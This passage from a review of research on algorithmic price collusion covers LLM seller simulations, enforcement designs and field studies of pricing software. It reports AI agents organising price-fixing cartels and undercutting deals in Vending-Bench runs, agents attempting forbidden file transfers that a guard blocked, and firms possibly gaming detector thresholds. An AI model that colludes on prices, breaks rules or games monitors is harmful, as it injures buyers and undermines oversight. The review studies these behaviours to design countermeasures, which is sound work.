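| **One of each** | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Across all the combinations, including those with GPT, mixed markets averaged 0.31 and unmixed ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Only the drop in the market with one of each remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and only on one of two tests. In that market, customers kept nearly all the benefit they would have had under competition.

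Opening prices explain much of the pattern. In every run, every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly levelled off, so a market with two Gemini sellers tends to settle at a high price. GPT agents never stopped adjusting their prices, and their rivals kept reacting to them. Only 11 of the 100 markets that included GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 that didn't.

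Again, the model that held prices up earned less than those that followed. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This difference shifted about a quarter of the possible collusive gain to DeepSeek. After period 30, Gemini lowered its price in only 22 per cent of cases when a rival had just undercut it, and Claude did so in 18 per cent.

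So these high prices do not depend on sellers punishing rivals that undercut them. If three rivals charge 2.05, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 raises its profit from 20 to 34 per hundred potential customers, and the others will probably not respond at once. By Calvano and colleagues' definition, this is not collusion. It resembles the "collusion by mistake" of learners that stop exploring too early, so a single seller that keeps testing lower prices could bring prices down.

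The two studies of variety suggest that only some differences between agents help prevent collusion. Differences in patience and information lowered prices, but differences between models did so only in some combinations. Pairing a model that leads with one that follows could be worse for customers than having every seller use the same model.

### Dividing a market without an agreement

Firms can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. Lin and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) with agents running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 in repeated Cournot competition. Two firms could each make the same two products, and each had a cost advantage in a different one. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply, although the agents could not communicate.

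Some specialisation is normal when costs differ, so the firms' output should be compared with the competitive outcome rather than an even split. Suppose two firms can each make two products, one for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the product that is cheaper for one firm is the more expensive one for the other. The price of each product is 100 minus its total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 23.3 units of its cheaper product and 13.3 of the other. Both products sell for 63.3, and each firm earns a total of 722. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it chooses the monopoly output of 30 units, the price rises to 70, and each firm earns 900.

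Either firm could then earn another 100 by selling 10 units of its rival's product, if the rival did not react. Staying out is therefore a form of cooperation, as in the cooperation game, and competitors who agreed to it would be a cartel. *Institutional AI* (2026), which tests enforced rules in a version of this market, notes that the firms had a persistent memory. Using a variety of models may not help much here either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired models from different providers in a market based on Lin's, the mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

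### Sellers that can message each other

All the collusion described so far is tacit at most, because the researchers let the agents interact only through the market. In Vending-Bench Arena, run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, several language models each run a simulated vending machine at the same location for a year. In a 2026 version with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the agents could also email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

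The three models were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others explicitly agreed, but nothing enforced the agreement. Sol at once cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to be the cheapest.

Claude Opus 4.6 had tried this before Sol. Inc. reports that it organised a "price cartel" by messaging rivals that ran on Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according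 to NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*.

These results concern open cartels, which competition law already covers, and provide little evidence about whether agents would collude without communicating. They show that some models will propose a cartel when they have the means. The set-up may also encourage both the deals and the betrayals. A simulation that ends after one year has a known last period, which makes deals harder to sustain. According to *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company, the instructions in the version for Claude Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down less profitable agents. An agent that must beat its rivals gains no advantage from a deal that enriches everyone equally, but it gains one if it alone breaks the deal.

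### Who chooses the conditions

The prices of 1.69 and 1.80 in the pricing experiments emerged in the sense that nobody chose them, but people did choose each of the conditions that produced them. Depending on a sentence in the prompt, prices were either halfway to the monopoly level or close to it or beyond. Prices also ranged from monopoly level to nearly competitive depending on what the agents saw of their rivals. The way the agents answered mattered mainly in combination with what they saw, and the effect of their similarity depended on which models competed.

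Each seller writes its own prompt and picks its own model. A platform that hosts the sellers could decide whether they see each other's prices as they change or only summaries. No single seller controls how similar they all are, though a popular vendor or a widely shared prompt could make them similar without anyone intending it.

A careful seller also cannot find out by asking a model whether it would lead them to collude. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would do so if it helped them set prices. It replied that it would not, and that such collusion is considered illegal and unethical in many places. In their experiment, agents built on an earlier version of GPT-4 had already set prices close to the monopoly level.

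## Experiments that add designed rules to colluding markets

Researchers can test a designed rule by running the same market with and without it. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did this with the Cournot market in which Lin and colleagues had seen each firm withdraw from one product. They ran the market 90 times with no rule, 90 times with a written ban and 90 times with an enforced rule.

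### A written ban and an enforced rule

Two firms make the same two products. Each product costs one firm 40 a unit and the other firm 50, and sells for 100 minus half the total output. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against the other two, which makes six line-ups with 15 runs per rule.

Every prompt included the written ban, which prohibited coordinating output, restricting output to raise prices, and specialising in one product while leaving the other to the competitor. It also included a warning about possible monitoring, but firms that ignored the ban faced no consequences.

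The enforced rule is a public graph that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted move between them:

| Status | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| **Active** | None | |
| **Warning** | A public notice | Expires after a set time |
| **Fined** | Loss of 35, 75 or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Two clean rounds earn a credit, which lowers the fine by one level |
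| **Suspended** | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

Each round, a simple program looks for signs of collusion. It checks whether the firms change their output in step, whether their outputs stay unusually similar, whether one firm dominates a product, and whether a firm concentrates on one product. A separate program then changes the firms' status if necessary. It can only make status changes in the published graph, and it logs each one. Before every decision, the firms read a notice with their current status, their fines and advice on how to recover.

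Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues want the expected penalty to be at least as large as the gain from colluding. In this market, a firm earns 1,444 per round in the Nash equilibrium. If each firm made only its cheaper product and chose the monopoly output of 60 units, it would earn 1,800, a gain of 356. A fine of 35 per cent of those earnings would take away 630, so it would deter a firm that expected to pay it at least 56 per cent of the time. If the fine were 100 per cent, a 20 per cent chance of paying it would be enough.

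### How enforcement changed the market

The main outcome is a "collusion tier" from 0 to 4, which combines two measures of how far the firms have divided the market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares for a product. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by its average output. The tier depends on how far each measure exceeds its value in the Nash equilibrium:

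| Tier | HHI excess | CV excess |
|---|---|---|
| **0, none** | Zero or less | Zero or less |
| **1, mild** | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| **2, moderate** | Above 15% | Above 25% |
| **3, strong** | Above 50% | Above 75% |
| **4, severe** | Above 80% | Above 150% |

From tier 1 up, exceeding either limit is enough, and slightly lower values count as strong or severe if both are high.

Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six line-ups:

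| Models | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 Mini and Gemini** | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| **Grok-4 Fast** | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| **Gemini and Grok** | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| **Grok and GPT-5 Mini** | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| **All** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Half of the runs without a rule ended in severe collusion, compared with 44 per cent under the written ban and 5.6 per cent under enforcement. The ban made no reliable difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the ban than without it.

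Runs with the same models are not fully independent, so the researchers also treated each line-up as a single observation. If enforcement had no effect, all six line-ups would move in the same direction only about 3 per cent of the time.

The firms did not obey right away. The programs took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. On average, the first sanction came in about the fifth round.

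### Whether the fines did the work, and whether buyers gained

The experiment cannot show that the fines caused the improvement, because firms under enforcement also read a new notice every round that advised them to diversify across products. The written ban never changed and included no feedback on how a firm was doing. Runs with the notices but without the fines would separate the two effects.

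The measures also favour the enforced rule. The detector flags high HHI and CV, and the researchers judge success by the same two measures. They set the fines and credits in pilot runs, partly according to how well those amounts reduced severe market division, although the reported results come from new runs. A firm could regain good standing once HHI fell to 0.65, which is 21 per cent above the competitive value of 0.54 and counts as moderate collusion by the study's own definition.

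A more serious problem is that the tiers do not measure prices. Lin and colleagues often saw each firm make about 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other, compared with 46.7 and 26.7 in the Nash equilibrium. This split has a CV excess of 224 per cent, which puts it in tier 4. But it raises total output of each product from 73.3 units to 85, which lowers the price from 63.3 to 57.5. Buyers pay less than under competition, and each firm earns 1,438 per round, slightly less than the competitive 1,444.

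Reported profits suggest that this may have happened often. Without a rule, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, which competing firms would earn in about 28 rounds. If these runs lasted 50 rounds, as Lin and colleagues' did, the firms earned little more than half of what they would have earned by competing. The study is therefore good evidence that enforcement can break up a pattern of behaviour that a written ban leaves in place, but weaker evidence that enforcement protects buyers.

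### Damages that the sellers cannot see

Garra measured prices, using two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the standard duopoly. The experiment had seven runs for each combination of rule and prompt:

| Rule | Average price, profit prompt | Collusion index, profit prompt | Runs above the competitive price, profit prompt | Collusion index, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | −0.17 |
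| **Written warning** | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | −0.04 |
| **Hidden damages** | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | −0.09 |
| **Random third seller** | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | −0.57 |

The warning told the agents that an antitrust regulator monitored the market and might penalise sustained high prices. It worked better than the written ban in the Cournot market, but prices in most runs stayed above the competitive level.

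The hidden damages follow an idea from the economist Joseph Harrington. In his model of a cartel, a fixed fine does not affect the price that the cartel eventually settles on, because the fine is the same at any price. Damages that grow with the overcharge do lower it. Garra deducts such damages from each seller's profit in every period:

profit shown to the agent = actual profit − detection probability × accumulated damages

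The detection probability depends on the collusion index:

0.02 + 0.8 × (average index over the last 25 periods − 0.2) + 0.5 × (latest rise in the index)

Neither bracket can be negative. The probability cannot exceed 1 and stays at zero until there are 25 periods to average. Accumulated damages are 0.9 times their previous value plus 0.15 times the seller's latest overcharge. The overcharge is the number of units the seller sold times the amount by which its price exceeds 1.473.

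If both sellers stay at a price of 1.73, the detection probability is 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.32. Each seller overcharges its customers by 11.0 per period, so its accumulated damages level off at 0.15 × 11.0 / 0.1 = 16.5. The deduction is about 5.2, which reduces each seller's profit from 31.2 to 26.0. At the monopoly price, the deduction is 16.3 and each seller keeps 17.4.

Competitive pricing earns 22.3, so the damages make the monopoly price less profitable than competing, though the price of 1.73 remains more profitable. Sellers that understood the formula could do best by colluding at about 1.65, where each would keep 26.9. The agents' average price was well below that, at 1.51. They may have lowered their prices because the deductions made high prices look less profitable in their early experiments, before they could find out which high price was still worth charging. Garra searched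 their plans for words such as "penalty" and found no clear sign that they had noticed the regulator.

Explicit advice might explain the improvement in the Cournot market, but the sellers here received no advice and prices still fell.

The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because the significance tests compare the two prompts under each rule, not one rule with another. The seven runs without a rule may also have been unusually collusive. All seven ended above the competitive price, but only 9 of 14 otherwise similar runs did when prices were in other currency units.

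### Why a third seller lowers prices

The random third seller has no strategy and each period draws a price between about 1.43 and 1.52, close to the competitive price for two sellers. It resembles a committed minority because the other sellers cannot persuade or punish it into changing its behaviour.

The low prices that followed have two possible causes. An extra seller takes customers from the others, so even sellers that had never colluded would charge less. Garra calculates that the competitive price for the two language-model sellers falls from 1.473 to 1.389 when the random seller is present, and the monopoly price falls from 1.925 to 1.563. The random seller may also disrupt collusion by making it harder for the two agents to follow each other's prices. The experiment cannot separate these effects. A test with a third seller that always matched the average price of the other two could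 separate them, because it would add competition without adding an independent price.

The index of −0.37 also exaggerates the result. The agents charged 1.325, only 0.064 below the new competitive price. The third seller makes the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices much narrower, so a small difference in price produces a large difference in the index. Both agents could also have earned more by raising their prices slightly, so prices below the competitive level are not an ideal target.

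### Written rules that agents follow

Written rules can work very well in other settings. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, reports 5,280 simulated tasks from the POLIS research programme. In the main experiment, an AI agent at one company holds a confidential file and needs a specialist to finish a job. The reward for using an outside specialist is 10 points, but the agent needs approval to send the file outside, and getting approval reduces the reward to 9. The reward for keeping the job inside the company varies from 10 down to 2.

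Four models each faced the same 96 scenarios under six sets of rules:

| Rule | Violations in 384 tasks | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **None stated** | 46 | 86.5% |
| **Short written rule** | 27 | 90.9% |
| **Detailed written rule** | 0 | 95.1% |
| **Detailed rule plus the file's original permission** | 7 | 93.5% |
| **Guard that checks the file's current permission** | 22 | 93.2% |
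| **Guard that checks the file's original permission** | 0 | 95.6% |

A guard here is a program that blocks forbidden actions. The detailed written rule worked as well as the better of the two guards. The other guard relied on a record that the agent's own actions could alter, and it worked less well, so effective enforcement depends on reliable information.

There were no violations under either the detailed rule or the better guard. Agents given the detailed rule never attempted one, while the better guard blocked attempts in 51 tasks. In 44 of those tasks, the agent then found a permitted way to finish the job.

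Differences between the two rules may explain why a written rule succeeded here and failed in the Cournot market. The office rule forbids one act and permits an alternative that loses the agent at most one point, and each agent can comply by itself. The Cournot ban covers a pattern that two firms create over many rounds. It does not specify how much specialisation is too much, although some is normal when costs differ, and the same prompt includes an instruction to maximise profit. This suggests that a written pricing rule would work better if it prohibited a specific action, such as charging more than a set margin over cost.

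However, stating a specific number in a rule can lead some agents to choose that number. In another POLIS experiment, four agents shared 100 units of computing power and could each receive at most 30. Some agents were told about this limit and others were not. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were supposed to maximise everyone's welfare, 16 of 256 asked for exactly 30 when they knew the limit, compared with 2 of 256 when they did not. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced this to zero. The effect is small, but a published price cap could likewise give sellers a number to converge on.

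### Platforms that reward price cuts

A marketplace can discourage collusion without fines by deciding which products buyers see. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) study rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices. Their theory predicts that such rules can help buyers considerably, even if the sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude.

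The simplest version of the rule would show buyers only the cheaper product. In the standard duopoly, sellers that competed under this rule would undercut each other until the price was close to the cost of 1. Consumer surplus would rise from 71.5 to about 100 per hundred potential customers, even though buyers would see only one product.

But the sellers could still collude by taking turns. The best price for a single displayed product is about 1.80, which earns 55.2. If the sellers alternate, each gets an average of 27.6. A seller that undercuts out of turn gets almost 55.2 once, and nothing afterwards if the other responds by pricing at cost. A seller that waits gets 55.2 in the next period and in every second period after that, which is worth more if the discount factor is above about 0.62. Without the rule, the threshold is 0.39. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 would still collude,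 and buyers would get a surplus of 29, compared with 33 under ordinary collusion.

This helps explain the results of Johnson and colleagues' simulations of sellers that used Q-learning. Steering could benefit both buyers and the platform, but sometimes only if it depended on the sellers' past behaviour and treated them unequally. Such rules stop the algorithms from rotating customers and splitting the profit. For example, a platform could keep favouring the seller that cut its price first, even after its rival matched the cut. A regulator might reasonably worry about giving a platform this much power over who sells.

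The platform also needs to know which prices are competitive. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) proposes that the platform learn a suitable rule through simulation. The platform commits to a rule that turns each pair of prices into a ceiling, and shows only sellers whose prices are at or below it. Two Q-learning sellers then adapt to this rule. The platform does not know the sellers' costs, so it has to find one rule that encourages competition whether costs are high or low.

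*Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing only the rules of exchange altered market outcomes about as much as large differences between model families did. In *House Rules*, language-model agents trading code in an online market made an average of 12.2 purchases in three hours when they could read public reviews, and 2.5 when they could not. Platforms that restrict information to prevent collusion could therefore also reduce trade if they remove information such as reviews.

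Information about which model each seller uses is easier to give up, because a market can usually work without it. When agents in *House Rules* could see which model family the others belonged to, one agent invited others built on its own model to coordinate. None replied, so this is only an anecdote.

### Auditing sellers by their regret

A regulator could also audit each seller's swap regret, the extra profit it would have made by replacing each price it charged with the best alternative. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang work out how to do this from the seller's records, without its source code or any information about how its rivals' programs work.

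To calculate regret, the auditor has to estimate how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. The seller's program must therefore choose its prices partly at random and record the probabilities. If it charges 1.60 with 2 per cent probability, the auditor gives each sale at that price a weight of 50. The average of these weighted sales over many periods is an unbiased estimate of demand at 1.60.

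Auditing a seller this way takes a lot of data. Suppose a seller has 15 possible prices, charges each at least 1 per cent of the time, and wants the auditor to measure its regret with 95 per cent confidence and an error of at most 5 per cent of the highest price. The formula in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* guarantees this after about 17 billion price decisions, which would take about 530 years for a seller that changed its price every second. Fewer decisions may be enough in practice, but there is no proof of that. Charging random prices also costs the seller some profit.

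*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* relaxes the requirement that sellers try every price. If a seller never charges a certain price, the auditor assumes the highest regret that fits the data. This lets sellers avoid prices they have good reason to dislike, but a competitive seller that experiments too little may fail the audit. The refined method still needs a lot of data, and the paper describes it as most suitable for online markets with very frequent transactions.

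The auditor must also know the seller's costs fairly well, because a high price may reflect a high cost. In the standard duopoly, both sellers could charge 1.73 without regret if their cost were 1.29 instead of 1. The monopoly price would look competitive at a cost of 1.53. Hartline, Long and Zhang's audit therefore passes a seller if any plausible cost would justify its prices. In simulations of the refined method, Q-learning sellers with supracompetitive prices failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs precisely, but could pass when the auditor considered costs far above the true one. The simulations tested whether an audit can detect high prices, but not whether the prospect of an audit would lower them.

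### Telling collusion from useful cooperation

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) divide the methods people use against collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. Governance includes independent oversight and testing agents in stages before full deployment. All these methods face what Idowu et al. call the boundary problem, how to prevent harmful collusion without also preventing useful cooperation.

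In the Cournot market, for example, each firm at the Nash equilibrium makes 26.7 units of a product that the other firm could make for 10 less per unit. If the firms specialised and kept total output the same, they would together save 533 per round, and buyers would pay no more. The harm comes from lower total output, but both the written ban and the enforced rule also discourage specialisation. A better rule would set a minimum total output or a maximum price, although the regulator would need to know more about the market to choose the right figure.

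Similar behaviour can also have innocent causes. Hartline, Long and Zhang point out that hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher then. A detector of simultaneous price rises would flag these hotels, but an audit of regret would not, because each hotel is responding sensibly to demand. Idowu and colleagues add that agents with similar designs or training data may act alike without coordinating. In a new kind of market, people may not yet know what competitive behaviour looks like.

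Leniency avoids some of these difficulties by relying on the sellers' own incentives. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee that protects the first seller to cut a high price. If rivals retaliate with price cuts, the regulator compensates that seller for the lost revenue. Retaliation no longer deters undercutting, so every seller has a reason to cut first. If they all expect this, prices fall at once and the regulator never has to pay.

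This would work against a price-trigger strategy, but not against learners that keep prices high by mistake, because their high prices don't depend on the threat of retaliation. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the rewards.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that sanctions should be proportional and reversible, and lists costly enforcement and cascades of punishment among the possible failures. The Cournot rule's sanctions were reversible as written, but firms earned only 30 credits in the runs that produced 427 fines.

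### What an enforcer would face in a real market

The regulators in these experiments had unusually good information. Garra's regulator knew the exact competitive and monopoly prices, and the Cournot detector had data on each firm's output of each product. A real regulator would have to estimate costs and demand, often from data that the sellers supply. Overestimating the competitive price would permit some collusion, and underestimating it would punish honest sellers.

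Some penalties need less information. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning platforms incurred a penalty when their prices exceeded the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and nearly disappeared when the penalty was large. Two sellers that charge the same high price would never incur it, but a seller that raised its price first would. The penalty may therefore be better at preventing collusion than at ending existing collusion.

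The simulated sellers also had no way to escape their penalties. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy an agent or change it slightly, then present it as a new one with a clean record. Fining the company that runs the agent would make this much less useful. Agents that learn what the detector looks for are harder to deal with. In the Cournot market, a firm could keep HHI just below 0.65, or find a way to restrict output without specialising. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognise that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds, and recommend testing their rule against deliberate attempts to do so.

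The failure of the written ban is also weak evidence about models that learned not to collude during training. The ban was a passage in a prompt that also told the agent to maximise profit. Training can affect how a model weighs such instructions, and models already differ widely in how readily they copy a forbidden shortcut or propose a cartel. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest training models on the cases, fines and recoveries recorded when a rule is enforced. A model trained this way might compete even where nobody enforces the rule, but it might also learn only to avoid the patterns that led to fines.

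## Data from markets where firms use pricing software

Researchers studying real markets have to compare firms that use pricing software with firms that don't, or the same firms before and after they adopt it, because they can't switch a rule on and off to see what changes, as they can in a simulation. Firms rarely reveal when they adopted such software or how it works. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) notes that most research on algorithmic collusion still relies on simulations.

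### Finding the petrol stations that use software

Petrol stations in Germany must report every price change to a public authority within a minute, and apps and websites pass the prices on to drivers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to study how pricing software affects competition. In the paper's 2021 version, the data cover 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The researchers calculated each station's margin by subtracting value-added tax and the regional wholesale price from the pump price.

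The researchers did not know which stations had adopted pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They measured how often each station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest change. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe this method in an article that summarises the accepted version of the paper and has the same title.

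About 20 per cent of stations met this test. Most of the coinciding breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when trade publications suggest the software became widely available. Every marker has its sharpest break in some week, so two breaks can coincide by chance, but chance coincidences would have been spread over the whole three years.

Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy the software when it has a capable manager or a competitor has just closed, and either could raise its margin anyway. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. Their instrument was the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. A high share suggests that headquarters was helping with training or subsidies, which should have little to do with conditions at any single station.

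The instrument is invalid if headquarters changed its general pricing policy while promoting the software. As a check, the researchers also used local broadband quality as an instrument, since the software needs a fast connection. In Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper, the broadband estimates pointed in the same direction but were about five times as large, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

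### Margins rose only where stations had competitors

In the accepted version, adopting pricing software raised margins by about 15 per cent on average. There was no such rise at stations without a competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none did.

This is the best evidence that the software weakens competition. If the software only predicted demand better or tracked costs more closely, monopolists should have gained too. A new pricing policy from headquarters would probably also have raised monopolists' margins. The 2021 version reports that the highest prices charged by monopolists fell after adoption.

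The estimates have changed between versions:

| Version | Stations classed as adopters | Average rise in margin after adoption | Rise where all stations adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **September 2020** | 30% | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
| **January 2021** | 30% | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| **Accepted version, 2023** | 20% | 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

Between the first two versions, the researchers also shortened the period in which the breaks had to coincide from eight weeks to four. They later stopped using the average size of price changes as a marker and added the responses to oil prices and weather. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a webinar by Ershov, reports a 30 per cent rise in margins for markets with two or three stations. In all the versions, margins rise only where stations compete, and in the smallest of these markets they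 rise only if every station adopts the software.

In the 2021 version, the 38 per cent amounted to 3.2 cents per litre. Pump prices in these markets rose by 4 cents per litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

### Why the rise took a year

Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing software. If the software had simply competed poorly, margins should have risen at once. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned tacitly collusive strategies over time.

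The stations' behaviour supports this. Where both stations had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after its rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Part of this finding follows from the method, because a faster response to rivals was one of the markers used to identify adopters. But this does not explain why stations responded faster to cuts and not to rises.

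The Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' experiment would have needed about eight years to learn to collude, even if they changed their prices every five minutes. If the stations' programs learned to collude within a year, they must have used a faster method or been partly trained before the stations adopted them.

The delay may also have occurred because managers needed months to trust the software or to notice that rivals now matched every price cut. Most stations adopted the software in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the data cover only about six months of higher margins in a typical market.

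It is also unclear which software the stations used. Harrington (2024) writes that many stations in Germany adopted a program from the Danish company a2i Systems, and a trade magazine reported in 2017 that the program was available there. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market. The published description of a2i's program suggests that it learns to predict sales from past data rather than trying out unprofitable prices to see how rivals react.

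Another possibility is that the stations followed a fixed rule. In 2015, Shell promised holders of its loyalty card that its German stations would match, within 30 minutes, the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. Earlier studies found that average petrol prices rose soon afterwards. Rivals had less reason to cut prices because they would gain few customers before Shell matched them. Assad and colleagues got similar results when they left out Shell stations and their direct competitors, so Shell's promise does not explain their findings. But it shows that matching price cuts can raise prices without any learning.

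### Rules that undercut and then reset

Many online sellers set prices with software that follows simple rules. On Amazon, sellers of the same product share a page, and most customers buy the offer that Amazon features there, which is usually the cheapest. A typical repricing program slightly undercuts the cheapest rival until it reaches a minimum price set by the seller. Some programs then stay at the minimum, while others raise the price to a maximum, a step sellers call resetting.

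Suppose two sellers each pay 2 for a product that customers will buy for up to 10. They take turns changing their prices, and after each change one customer buys from the cheaper seller. Seller B always undercuts seller A by 1. Seller A does the same, except that it returns to 10 if its price would otherwise fall below 6.

| Turn | A's price | B's price | Who sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (A resets)** | 10 | 5 | B, at 5 |
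| **2** | 10 | 9 | B, at 9 |
| **3** | 8 | 9 | A, at 8 |
| **4** | 8 | 7 | B, at 7 |
| **5** | 6 | 7 | A, at 6 |
| **6** | 6 | 5 | B, at 5 |

A would now have to charge 4, so it resets its price and the cycle starts again. Customers pay 6.67 on average, although the product costs the sellers only 2. Over the six turns, A earns 10 and B earns 18. If both sellers only undercut each other, the price would fall until neither made much profit. As in some of the markets with language models, the seller that keeps the price up earns less than the one that follows, but more than it would in a price war.

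Neither program learns or punishes anyone. B's rule is aggressive, but prices stay high only because B undercuts A's latest price instead of going straight to the lowest profitable price.

Musolff measured both kinds of rule in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*. Sellers that began using repricing software cut their prices by 16.9 per cent, and market prices fell by 9.7 per cent, so customers benefited at first. But when a seller adopted a resetting rule in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent.

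A fall of 9.7 per cent followed by a rise of 11.4 per cent would leave prices about where they started. The two estimates come from different events, so this is only a rough guide to how a single product's price changes. Musolff's model predicts a worse outcome, in which prices average the monopoly price over the cycle. It also suggests that resetting could become much more common if the available software stays the same. So far, price cycles have been rare, even among products where at least one seller uses the software.

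Unlike the petrol study, this one can link higher prices to a particular kind of rule. It is therefore good evidence that software can soften competition, but not that software learns to do so by itself. The resetting rules are also designed rules, but software companies developed them for sellers, to avoid price wars.

### When one seller reacts faster

Prices can also rise because one seller changes its price more often than another. In the 2019 version of *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay use hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs at five large online retailers and find evidence that the retailers have different pricing technologies. In the published version (2023), they report that some retailers can change prices more often than others and respond to rivals automatically. They also show in a model that simple algorithms can raise prices even when the sellers compete.

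Suppose one seller in the standard duopoly sets its price once a week, while the other's software reacts within minutes and always charges the most profitable price given the slow seller's current one. The slow seller can expect the fast one to follow any price cut with a cut of its own and any increase with a smaller increase. The slow seller's best price is then about 1.64, and the fast seller responds with about 1.54, both above the competitive price of 1.473.

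Per hundred potential customers, the slow seller earns 23.7 and the fast one 29.4, compared with 22.3 each when they set prices at the same time. Neither threatens the other, and the fast seller always maximises its immediate profit. The slow seller might still fail an audit of swap regret, because it could have earned 25.3 by charging 1.50 if the fast seller had stayed at 1.54.

*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that a single firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices for everyone. In the German data, however, margins stayed the same when only one of two stations adopted pricing software. The other station may not yet have expected its rival to match every price cut, and so saw no reason to charge more.

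Differences in information can have a similar effect. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied petrol retailers that had shared detailed, frequently updated price data. After an antitrust settlement, one firm lost access to its rivals' data while the others kept access. Competition softened and margins rose. Byrne and colleagues explain that a firm that can't see its rivals' prices is in effect committed to its own. It can't respond to every small price cut, so the others have less reason to fear a price war.

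This suggests that a rule meant to prevent collusion by hiding prices from some sellers may be worse than no rule. Bichler and colleagues' language models also kept prices well above cost when only one of them could see the other's price.

More recent field evidence suggests that algorithms can also help customers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies sellers whose algorithms choose both prices and advertising bids. It finds that the more effort it takes consumers to search for and compare products, the less algorithms raise prices, or the more they lower them. One explanation is that the algorithms learn to bid less against each other for advertising and pass some of the savings on to customers. The weaker competition would then hurt the platform that sells the advertising, rather than the customers.

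### A convention among Nasdaq dealers

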